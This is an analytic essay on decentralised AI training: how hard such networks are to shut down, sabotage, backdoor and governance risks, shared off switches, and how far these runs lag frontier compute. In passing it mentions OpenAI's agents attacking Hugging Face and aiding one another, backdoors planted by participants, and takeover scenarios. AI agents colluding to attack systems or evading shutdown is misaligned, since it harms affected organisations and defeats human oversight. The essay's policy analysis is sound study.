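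A part lost from a network using Long and colleagues' method would be hard to replace. Because the parts keep changing together, an old backup of one part would no longer fit its neighbours. Restoring the network would require either backups of all 20 parts from the same moment or a new part trained to fit the other 19.

The formula leaves out recruitment, which can greatly improve the model's chance of survival. Suppose the authority removes each node with a 50% chance every day. If nobody joins, the sharded model has a 0.2% chance of surviving three days. If newcomers replace all the lost nodes before the next day's removals, the model has about a 2% chance of failing each day and a 56% chance of lasting a month.

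The network could also keep more copies of each part. With 20 holders for each part, the chance of surviving an 80% removal rate rises from 10% to 79%. But this makes the model easier to steal. By Long and colleagues' approximation, doubling the copies in a 20-part network makes a thief with a given share of the nodes about a million times more likely to collect a usable set of parts, although the chance starts out very low.

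The formula also assumes that the authority removes each node independently, which favours the network. If the participants rented their 200 nodes in equal numbers from five cloud companies, orders to four companies would remove 80% of the nodes at once, and an order to the fifth would remove the rest.

Shared software creates a similar risk. Bittensor is a network that pays people in its own digital currency for AI work and records the payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. In July 2024, a thief took about $8 million from its users' separate accounts. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* reports that the network's foundation traced the theft to one malicious software package.

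### How checking the work affects the chance of stopping it

A network that pays for work has to catch people who fake it. Ideally, each participant would send a short proof that they had done the computation correctly. When Long wrote, nobody could produce such proofs efficiently enough for frontier models. One obstacle is that computers round numbers, so two machines can get slightly different results from the same calculation even when both participants are honest.

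Long's alternative is for participants to put down a deposit before they contribute. The network repeats a sample of their work, and anyone it catches submitting bad work loses the deposit. This makes cheating unprofitable but not impossible. Long points out that outsiders who believed a training run was dangerous could deliberately contribute enough bad work to ruin it and accept losing their deposits. If near-perfect proofs came to need little computation, the network would reject the bad work. He thinks the only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting the communications infrastructure that connects the machines.

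Better checking of training updates therefore protects honest participants, but it also removes a way to stop training in an emergency by sending bad updates. This method has serious limits anyway. Competitors and vandals could use it as easily as a government could, and it works only during training, because bad updates can't spoil a finished model.

Checks that fall well short of proof already make sabotage harder. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. A program called a validator ran quick checks on every contribution, tested some on small samples of data to see whether they improved the model, and chose which to use. The software also limited how far any one participant could shift the result. On average, about 24 participants submitted work in each round and the validator accepted about 17. This protection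 depended on the validator, so anyone who could turn the validator off could also have interrupted the run.

### Who still holds a switch

The kind of network Long described did not yet exist. Kryś and colleagues still knew of none in 2025, but they saw no clear solution to the No-Off problem if someone built one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

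Such networks are also some way from training the most capable models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calls decentralised training strictly harder than centralised training, mainly because of slow connections. The Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026) found in October that frontier training was still concentrated.

The largest public training runs since Kryś and colleagues wrote have kept some central control, though Covenant-72B came close to having none. Its developers, Lidin and colleagues, let people join and leave freely, whereas INTELLECT-1's developers had approved each participant. At least 70 participants helped train Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. Lidin and colleagues expected each of them to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are chips for data centres rather than home computers.

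The run still depended on several organisations. The validator chose no more than 20 contributors per round. Participants exchanged their results through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and Bittensor's blockchain coordinated the work. An order to Cloudflare or to whoever ran the validator would have interrupted training, at least until the participants found a replacement.

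As with INTELLECT-1, each participant held a complete copy, so such an order would have left many copies of the half-trained model in existence. The team has since published the finished weights, so Covenant-72B can no longer be recalled. A company that trained the same model in one building and published its weights would have given up just as much control.

Node-0 had 303 participants and more than 1,700 GPUs. It was more decentralised in one respect, because machines that held the same part of the model averaged their results among themselves, without a central server. But the network had an "authorizer" that admitted machines, and seed nodes through which new machines found the others. Shutting these down would have stopped recruitment, which Long's argument depends on. The machines already taking part could have continued, but the network would have shrunk as participants left.

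Snewin reports that averaging in Node-0 often failed partway through, and that machines sometimes averaged with only 10% of their peers. These problems may help explain why Pluralis took over the averaging in the later Pluralis-8B run. Builders who want to remove the last coordinator may have to accept a slower or less reliable network.

Another approach is to keep the coordinator but not run it on a single server. Nous Research, a startup, does this in its Psyche network with a smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers run jointly. The company's *Democratizing AI* describes this coordinator as the authority on the state of a training run, and the company calls the network "censorship-resistant". Seizing one machine would not stop the coordinator. However, according to Lidin and colleagues, participants still needed approval to join Psyche's run to train a 40-billion-weight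 model.

A blockchain may have someone in charge. The Opentensor Foundation is behind Bittensor, which The Block calls a decentralised AI project. During the 2024 theft, the foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26 p.m. By 7:41 p.m. it had stopped all transactions on the network by putting the computers that validate them behind a firewall. This was done to stop a theft and would not have erased a model from anyone's machine, but it could have frozen the payments that keep participants involved.

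People disagree about how much control anyone now has over Bittensor. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of "decentralization theatre". Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to the company's projects and effectively controlled the three-person group whose signatures authorise network upgrades. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments and no privileges beyond those of other holders of the currency. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that Steeves did not address the claim about upgrades. If Dare is right, a government could pressure one person to change the whole network's software.

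Many of these control points are easy to replace. The project CrowdGPT keeps its starting weights on Hugging Face, which could delete them. But CrowdGPT also publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, which lets anyone confirm that a copy from elsewhere is identical. Deleting the original would delay newcomers only until someone posted another copy. Participants in a run like Covenant-72B could also move to another storage company. Orders to suppliers can therefore delay a network, but they stop it permanently only if it can't replace those suppliers.

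A validator or an upgrade key is harder to replace, because the participants have to agree on whom to trust instead. These are also the controls that some developers most want to eliminate. Kryś and colleagues list full decentralisation among Prime Intellect's stated goals, and Pluralis has a similar ambition. If they succeed, a government will have to deal with each machine's owner individually. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives the example of a Google DeepMind training method that can divide a model among many sites. If the owners refused to cooperate, authorities might have to act against 256 separate entities, some possibly in other countries.

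## The case that spreading AI out is safer even if it is harder to stop

If a government cannot stop a dangerous AI network with 256 uncooperative owners, it also cannot stop a similar network that is harmless but annoys it. Some advocates of decentralised AI think this protection for harmless networks outweighs the danger. Long argues that, despite the No-Off problem, open methods, shared governance and wider access would make his network less risky overall than "today's centralized regimes". Ben Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, calls open, decentralised AI the safest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Like Long, he has a stake in the answer, since he is building a system called Hyperon to run on a blockchain network with no central owner, and he admits to having "my own horse in the AGI race".

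### A switch is also a threat

Anyone who can turn off an AI system that other people depend on can threaten to do so to make demands. A government could press a company to stop its model criticising ministers, or to withdraw the service from an opposition party or a neighbouring country.

Long worries particularly about influence over what people believe. Students already ask models to explain integration by parts, and he expects them to also ask whether oligopolies are bad. If most schools used tutors built on a few models, students' "worldviews would largely be shaped by a single source", and its design would be secret. He also objects that the few countries with leading developers regulate the models for everyone, although most users live elsewhere and have no say. This happened in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

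Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the Ethereum blockchain, shares this distrust of central control in *d/acc*. The term "d/acc" is his name for speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power. He writes that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His example is the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and that governments would exempt them from any safety rule. If he is right, a government's off switch for AI would not cover the armed forces.

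Supporters of compute controls concede much of this. Sastry and colleagues say that such controls could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes", and that companies might influence the regulator to serve their own interests. They also warn that hackers or a misaligned AI system could use a remote kill switch to disable other people's computers. They would consider remote shutdown only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

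But decentralising a model does not necessarily divide the power over it. In Long's scheme, ownership depends on how much compute people contribute, and he points out that the owners of large data centres can contribute too. If everyone contributed in proportion to the compute they had, the five companies that hold most of the compute would own most of the model. Goertzel accepts that "open ecosystems are distorted by their best-resourced players" and that big holders can capture a network where votes depend on money. He wants to weight votes by reputation and set constitutional limits on what the majority can do, but he describes capture as an unsolved problem.

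The danger of abuse also depends on the kind of switch. A switch that can only stop every chip at once is a poor tool for a censor who wants to cut off particular users or change particular answers, because the censor would lose its own AI as well. Most of the fear of abuse is about selective control, which a company has over its customers and a government may have over the company.

Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, whom Qureshi interviewed in December 2025, also warns that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree. One remedy she favours is ensuring that several branches of government have the best AI systems, which would divide control without dispersing any hardware.

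### One fault in every copy

If everyone relies on the same AI system, a single fault can affect everyone at once. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, an MIT Media Lab paper by Singh, Lu and colleagues, claims that spreading control over many parties lowers the risk of "catastrophic failures stemming from a single compromised component".

Using several AI systems with unrelated faults, rather than one system, greatly reduces the risk that every hospital and bank loses the same service on the same day. But it increases the risk of catastrophe if one faulty system is enough to cause one. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. If the whole world uses one system, there is a 10% chance that a fault affects everyone. If people divide themselves among ten systems, the chance that all ten are faulty is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is faulty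 rises to 65%.

The benefit comes from having many different models, not from having many owners of one model. Every copy of Covenant-72B has the same weights, so a fault in one copy is a fault in all of them. A company that runs its model centrally can quickly correct it for every user, but nobody can make the holders of open weights install a correction. Long's plan has the same problem, because he wants to pool hardware to build models larger than any company could. If he succeeded, students everywhere might end up with tutors built on the network's one large model, and would again be learning from a single source.

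Opening the training to strangers can also introduce faults. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that "anonymity allows malicious actors to poison the system without accountability", and that a participant could plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). They suggest that well-equipped "super-nodes" enforce the rules. This seems sensible, but it recreates a small group with special powers, and a government could pressure that group or send it an order.

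### Open recipes and the pressure to race

Long thinks openness would deal with hidden faults. Companies keep their data and methods secret, so customers can test whether a model is generally useful but can't tell how it will behave in rare situations or whether someone has tampered with it. In his network, everyone would know the training data, the algorithms and any changes, which he says would remove "this entire risk category".

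That claim is too strong. A published recipe lets outsiders look for poisoned data, but they would have to search trillions of words, and Long himself allows that dangerous behaviour can emerge in training without anyone planting it. His scheme also hides the finished weights to protect the participants' income, so outsiders could study the recipe but not the model it produces. Openness and decentralisation are separate choices, since a company could publish its data and methods while keeping its model in one building with an off switch.

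Goertzel expects openness for a different reason. Much of Hyperon's reasoning would consist of explicit logical steps and short programs that people could read, unlike the billions of weights in an ordinary model. But this advantage comes from the design, so it would remain if one company ran the system. Goertzel concedes that Hyperon has not yet outperformed the leading companies' models.

Long also hopes that shared ownership would ease the race between developers, who cut corners on safety because they fear their rivals will get ahead. A network that paid its participants might gather more compute than any company, and then everyone would do better by joining than by competing. His precedent is Bitcoin, whose users earn money by running computers that secure the currency. Those computers drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, around seventy times as much as the 350,000 AI chips that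 Meta planned to buy in 2024 would draw at full power. This shows that payment can attract a lot of hardware, but it is weaker evidence that such a network could train AI, because training requires the machines to exchange far more data.

Even a network that big might not end the race. Companies and armies could decline to join, and two networks could compete as fiercely as two companies. Long expects market forces to push participants towards the most useful model at the lowest cost. Much the same forces give companies a reason to skimp on safety tests, and a network would need some way to make its participants pay for testing that brings them no income.

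### Whether the owners would stop a model that pays them

There is no record of how participants in a network like Long's would vote on shutting down their own model, and their incentives give them reason to keep it running.

A network with 1,000 equal participants might earn $1 billion a year, or $1 million each. If experts found a 1% chance that its model would cause $1 trillion of damage in the coming year, the expected damage would be $10 billion, ten times the income, and the world would be better off without the model. But if the damage fell evenly on eight billion people, each participant's expected share would be $1.25, so a participant who thought only of money would vote to keep the model running.

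A company's shareholders face the same temptation, but a government can overrule them, fine them or make them pay for the damage afterwards. All three are harder when participants are anonymous and spread across many countries. A participant who feared for their own life might vote against their financial interest, but they would still need a majority to agree with them in time. When a thief attacked Bittensor in 2024, the network stopped within about fifteen minutes because a foundation acted alone.

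Long's case for collective control is stronger for smaller decisions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it for harmful purposes. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with a single GPU and $200. In Long's network, nobody would have the full weights, so a person who wanted a harmful version would have to persuade many others to agree. His scheme is probably safer than open weights in this respect, but it may not be safer than a company that guards its weights well.

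### Whether many systems would check one another

The remaining argument is that a dangerous AI would do less harm in a world full of other capable AIs. Goertzel compares a decentralised network to an immune system, with thousands of independent people looking for faults and sharing repairs. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies the idea to a well-known scenario in which the leading AI eventually kills off humanity. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters to protect against germs by the same date.

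This works only if the second-strongest AI is not far behind, and that depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one system has a three-month lead and the power of both doubles every year. The leader is then always about 19% more powerful. If their power instead grew a thousandfold every year, the same lead would make the leader more than five times as powerful. Goertzel recognises the problem and writes that if AI begins to improve itself in a sudden leap, being first could mean controlling the whole future, though he doesn't claim to know whether such a leap will happen.

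Defenders also need more than equal power, because they have to stay ahead in every field, while attackers need only a brief lead in one. Goertzel says defence depends on how quickly the harm follows the act, whether anyone can see it coming or trace it, how far it spreads, whether there is a cure, and how fast defenders adapt. Computer security does fairly well by these measures, because people can patch a hacked machine and share the patch within hours. Biology does badly, and he admits that no response "can un-release a pathogen". He imagines a group whose AI is only a tenth as capable as the global network but can still design a pathogen that kills most of humanity.

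Someone also has to build the defences in advance. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of Buterin's essay, one commenter asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem arose, and adds that even Covid did not lead to massive investment in defences. Buterin would probably agree with part of this, since in *d/acc* he criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. He argues that if attack is easier than defence, spreading AI out leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent power by offering protection.

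AI systems might instead help one another, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Those agents all belonged to one company, so the episode is weak evidence about systems with different makers and owners, but it shows that having many agents is not a safeguard in itself.

Diffusion therefore helps defenders about as much as attackers when damage is visible and repairable, but it favours attackers when one undetected success is enough. Sastry and colleagues conclude from this that society should use the large computers it can still govern to develop defences before dangerous abilities reach small computers it can't govern.

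### Sharing the switch

Most of these writers would accept something between a single off switch and no switch at all. Buterin's proposal is the most detailed. If he became convinced that legal liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that stopped it from running without weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which had no ties to the military. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so the bodies could not license one owner and cut off another, which would make it difficult to exempt an army or punish a dissident. Laptops and other consumer devices would need no signatures.

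Requiring all three signatures prevents two bodies from carrying on recklessly without the third, but it also lets any one of them cause a needless halt by refusing to sign. Sastry and colleagues discuss a similar "start switch" for large training runs, which they compare to the locks on nuclear weapons that open only with several people's consent. They warn that it might give enormous power to everyone who holds a veto.

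The number of signatures required determines which mistake is more likely. Suppose each body independently has a 5% chance of refusing to sign when there is no danger and a 20% chance of signing when there is danger. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for others.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of a needless halt | Chance of no halt when there is danger |
|---|---|---|
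| All three | 14% | 0.8% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 10% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 49% |

The first rule suits people who mainly fear runaway AI, and the last suits people who mainly fear abuse of the switch. The middle rule looks attractive to anyone who fears both. But three governments under the same pressure would not decide independently, so having three would help less than the table suggests.

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel applies shared consent to a decentralised network. The most valuable part of Hyperon would be the program that chooses the next step of reasoning. He would split this program into encrypted pieces held by different nodes, which would work out each step together without any node seeing the whole. Everyday questions would need one machine or a small committee. A task that could contribute to a catastrophe would need a large group of nodes and human review. If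 such a task needed 67 of 100 nodes, for example, 34 could block it by refusing.

This would restore a partial off switch, because the network could refuse one kind of task and carry on with the rest. Goertzel acknowledges that an authorised group can still ask for something terrible, that someone might obtain a majority by creating fake participants, and that a patient observer might train an imitation on the network's answers. The method does not help with a model whose complete weights people already have.

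Another compromise is to put central limits on only the most dangerous AI systems. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing, which would leave most people unaffected, since AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022. But some dangerous systems may be small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. The US order of 2023 accordingly set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences (10^23) than for others (10^26). A limit low enough to catch every worrying biological model would also catch a lot of harmless research.

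Rules could restrain whoever gives a shutdown order. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal limits on what regulators may control, a review of the controls at least once a year, inspectors inside the agency, protection for whistle-blowers, and a right to challenge decisions in court. None of these measures sets an end date for a shutdown. Buterin intends his pause to last a year or two, but the chips in his design would restart only when the three bodies resumed signing.

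Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who also co-wrote the compute paper with Sastry, proposes dividing the development itself among non-profit laboratories in several countries. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he describes how they would work on defences against rogue AI under democratic oversight. He wants to avoid both a single point of failure and too much power in one place. Because the laboratories would be few and known, governments could still order them to shut a system down.

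### Which mistake people could undo

Long and Goertzel agree with the supporters of concentration that somebody might one day need to stop a dangerous AI. The two sides disagree about whether harm is more likely to come from the wrong people controlling an off switch or from not having one, and about which of these the world could recover from.

A mistaken shutdown is fairly easy to reverse if the weights survive, although patients and businesses may suffer in the meantime. Adding an off switch to a decentralised system is harder, because published weights cannot be withdrawn and a network designed to have no controller is difficult to bring under control later. A cautious government therefore has a reason to keep the switch for now, since it can allow decentralisation later but cannot easily undo it.

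But the government may never want to give up the switch. A ruler who used control of AI to disable opponents could also take over the courts and elections meant to limit that control, and then the loss might be as permanent as any other. The case for keeping a switch is strong in countries where judges can overrule the people who hold it, but much weaker elsewhere.

Goertzel doubts that the choice between centralised and decentralised AI will remain open. If advanced AI can run on ordinary scattered computers, governments will have no large sites to watch, and people will only be able to choose which kind of decentralised system to build. Buterin similarly thinks that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so he regards a pause in industrial computing as a temporary measure, useful mainly because it gives people time to prepare their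 defences.

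## Whether the most capable models can be trained without large data centres

Goertzel's prediction depends on scattered computers being able to train models as capable as those the leading companies build. Nobody had managed this by December 2026. Covenant-72B, which appears to be the largest model a decentralised network has trained, took about a thousandth of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Slow internet connections were once the main obstacle, but engineers have found ways around much of that problem, and the networks now mainly lack chips.

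### Why developers train in one place

Developers usually spread training over many machines by giving each group of machines its own copy of the model and a different share of the text. At each step, every group calculates small changes to the model's weights. The groups exchange these changes, average them and apply the average, which keeps the copies identical.

Each list contains one number for every weight. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes per number, that comes to

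72 billion × 2 bytes = 144 gigabytes.

In ordinary training, machines exchange data at every step. The links in a data centre can carry 144 gigabytes in seconds, but an internet connection of 100 megabits per second needs about 3.2 hours, and a long training run has hundreds of thousands of steps. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) in this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

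Distance also adds delay. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher interviewed for Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, points out that data loses time at every connection and that light in optical fibre travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Erdil thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. The machines also have to finish each step together, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. This is harder to manage with volunteers, who may leave during training, than in a company's own building, where broken chips can be replaced.

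A network can save time by exchanging updates less often and sending less data each time. If compression shrank the 144 gigabytes by a factor of 146, the transfer would take about 80 seconds instead of 3.2 hours. That is still too long to wait after every training step, but tolerable once every twenty minutes.

### DiLoCo and its successors

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method that lets sites work alone for long stretches. It works in rounds, like the federated learning that Google developed for phone keyboards. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and sends out the difference. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared weights, and begin another round. With a plain average, the update is

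new shared weights = old shared weights − average of (old shared weights − each site's weights).

Suppose one weight starts at 10, and training moves it to 8 at one site and 9 at another. The decreases of 2 and 1 average 1.5, so the new shared weight is 8.5. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so if earlier rounds lowered this weight too, the update lowers it a little below 8.5. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum produces a much better model than plain averaging does.

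The sites can train for as many as 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. But the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo at anything like that scale, so the sixfold figure is a rough guess.

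Covenant-72B combined this approach with heavy compression. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. It added what it had left out to later updates, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. Lidin and colleagues put the total saving at more than 146-fold. They seem to have measured this against four-byte numbers, and the saving against two-byte numbers would be about half as large. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for 70 seconds on average, so their chips were idle for only about 5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, which had a seventh as many weights, the figure was about 18%.

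DiLoCo still sends the whole update at once, while the sites wait. Streaming DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them one at a time. With 24 fragments, each exchange carries 6 gigabytes instead of 144. Each site keeps training while a fragment is being sent and applies the result a few steps later. This short delay barely affects the quality of the model. But the sites still have to train at the same pace, so a failure at one site can stop the run.

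Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes that requirement. A central program called the syncer holds the shared weights, and each site trains at its own speed. When a fragment of the weights is due for an update, the syncer collects it from the sites that are ready and waits briefly for slower ones. It averages the versions it receives, giving more influence to sites that have processed more text, and sends back the result. The syncer leaves out any site that has failed and lets it rejoin later.

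Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this by simulating a system of 1.2 million chips that each broke down about once a year, so one broke down about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training spent 58% of the available time on useful work, even when it could continue without the broken chips. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight sites spent 88%. They also trained a real model with 5 billion weights under the same pattern of failures, and its average scores were within one percentage point of those from ordinary training.

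Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is modest for a data centre but 20 to 50 times faster than the home connection in the earlier example. The published comparisons with ordinary training stop at 9 billion weights, so they don't show how the method would perform on a frontier model, although Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that it compared better as models grew.

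A Decoupled DiLoCo run can survive the loss of a whole site. If a run had eight sites in eight countries, a government that cut the power to the one on its territory would slow the training by about an eighth. Google could still end the run at any time, since it operates the syncer and all the sites. The method therefore makes a run harder to stop for a government that controls only some of the sites, but has little effect on one that can give orders to Google.

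### What decentralised networks have trained

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two earlier decentralised models and with models that developers had trained in single clusters. One of their tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects ranging from law to physics, on which guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures below come from a standard rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. For Covenant-72B, this gives

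6 × 72.7 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Where it was trained | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 33% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | Over the internet | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 24% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67% |
| K2 Diamond (LLM360) | One cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 66% |
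| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | One cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 66% |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and was trained with a little over half the compute. It scored about four points lower on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of everyday reasoning. This is good evidence that strangers on the internet can train a model of this size without seriously damaging it, but weaker evidence that their network was as efficient as a data centre, because Covenant-72B also had newer data and a different training recipe.

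INTELLECT-1's low score is mostly due to how little compute went into it. Its training network had 112 H100 chips at its largest. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute. But more compute does not guarantee a better model. Consilience used about five times as much as INTELLECT-1 and did no better than guessing on MMLU.

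Covenant-72B was still a small operation by the standards of the leading companies. At the minimum of eight chips each, the 20 contributors in a full round would have used 160 chips, about a hundredth as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B, though Meta's chips were slightly older.

No decentralised run larger than Covenant-72B seems to have finished between March, when Lidin and colleagues published their results, and early December 2026. Pluralis-8B, released in July, took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's total. But most of its contributors had consumer graphics cards that could not have held a 72-billion-weight model. They could take part because each handled only one stage of the model. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. According to Avraham and colleagues, the network processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a centralised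 H100 system, and the model ended up only slightly worse than one they trained centrally for comparison.

Dividing a model into stages also becomes more practical as models grow. Doubling the width of a model roughly doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within each one, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. But a network of home computers would have to become far larger to train a frontier model. At the pace of the Pluralis-8B run, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 400 years.

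### How far the networks are behind

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier runs. The decentralised runs were growing faster, at about 20-fold a year compared with 5-fold, which would shrink the gap by a factor of four each year. A 1,000-fold gap would then close in

log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5 years.

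Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, or mid-2031. It doubts that the networks can keep growing so quickly for that long, and thinks they are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade.

Results since then support that doubt. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a decentralised run of about 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, apparently still the largest, used about a twentieth of that compute. One slow year doesn't disprove a trend that began in 2020, and a larger run may be under way. Meanwhile, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

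Epoch AI used two earlier projects to judge how large a decentralised training network could eventually become. At their peak, Folding@home's volunteers had enough raw computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin's participants have spent around $30 billion on equipment, which could buy enough AI chips for a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, several times larger than Grok 4's. Both comparisons are optimistic. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's total doesn't translate directly, because protein simulations and AI training are very different. Bitcoin took many years to attract its equipment, and its machines can't train AI models.

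The gap looks smaller for some leading models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is at most about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B took, and below the reporting threshold that the 2023 US order set for most models.

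A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. That would require some 3,600 participants with eight chips each, whereas Covenant-72B was limited to 20 participants at a time. If the efficiency loss grew with the number of sites as Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests, the network would need about five times as much compute again. Enough chips exist, since 29,000 H100s are only about 0.15% of the AI compute that companies had sold by the end of 2025. But a network would have to persuade thousands of owners to contribute chips that most of them could rent out instead.

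### Why large companies may gain the most

Google's researchers invented DiLoCo, and a company with several data centres can use it at least as well as volunteers can. These companies often lack enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a training run that draws ten gigawatts and performs 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4, in about 100 days. A single site may be unable to supply that much power, but linked sites could. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, quoted in *multicluster training*, calls training across data centres "inevitable" at the scale that companies are approaching.

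Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can quickly copy any improvement that volunteers make and because better communication does not reduce the number of chips a run requires. The best chips are also too expensive for most people, partly because of their fast memory, which can account for nearly half the cost. If this is right, frontier training runs will spread over more sites but each will still have one owner, as with GPT-4.5, so a single order will still be enough to stop a run.

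Such a run would also be fairly easy to find. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate AI through compute, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies owned data centres capable of frontier training, even counting runs that span several sites. Anyone else would have to spend millions or billions of dollars on buildings. Linking those buildings would require a lot of optical fibre, and the construction would be hard to miss. Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. Low-communication methods reduce the need for fibre, as the 12-billion-weight run on ordinary links showed, but they don't reduce the number of chips someone has to buy.

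Smaller developers would benefit too. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after OpenAI released its o1 models, argues that almost everyone in AI research has a reason to improve these methods, including startups, universities and Chinese developers who face US export controls. Smaller developers may gain more in relative terms than large companies, because a company with ten data centres could build a bigger one instead, while a university with a few hundred GPUs has no other way to take part in a large run. The essay also warns that rules based on the compute at a single facility will work less well as training spreads out. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) similarly finds that developers might escape rules aimed at large clusters by training on scattered hardware, and recommends countermeasures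 including chip tracking and whistleblowing.

### If dangerous models need less compute

The large companies' lead is reassuring only if dangerous abilities stay limited to models near the frontier. To build a model that a government would want to stop, a decentralised network only has to reach a dangerous level of ability, even if better models exist. The compute needed to reach a given level falls as training methods improve. According to Hyperdimensional's essay, a model with 8 billion weights could match GPT-4's original scores on important tests 18 months later.

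If decentralised runs grew only fourfold a year, well below their earlier rate, and better methods halved the compute needed each year, the 200-fold gap between Covenant-72B and a 10^26 FLOP model would close in about two and a half years. The leading companies would have stronger models by then, but a decentralised model would be about as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026.

The Anthropic figure has alarmed some people who hoped to control AI through compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, inspectors would have to watch many more clusters. In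 a reply, Vladimir Nesov argues that the effect depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and suspects that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's figures are guesses, but Anthropic's statement doesn't rule them out because it covers only "most" of its models.

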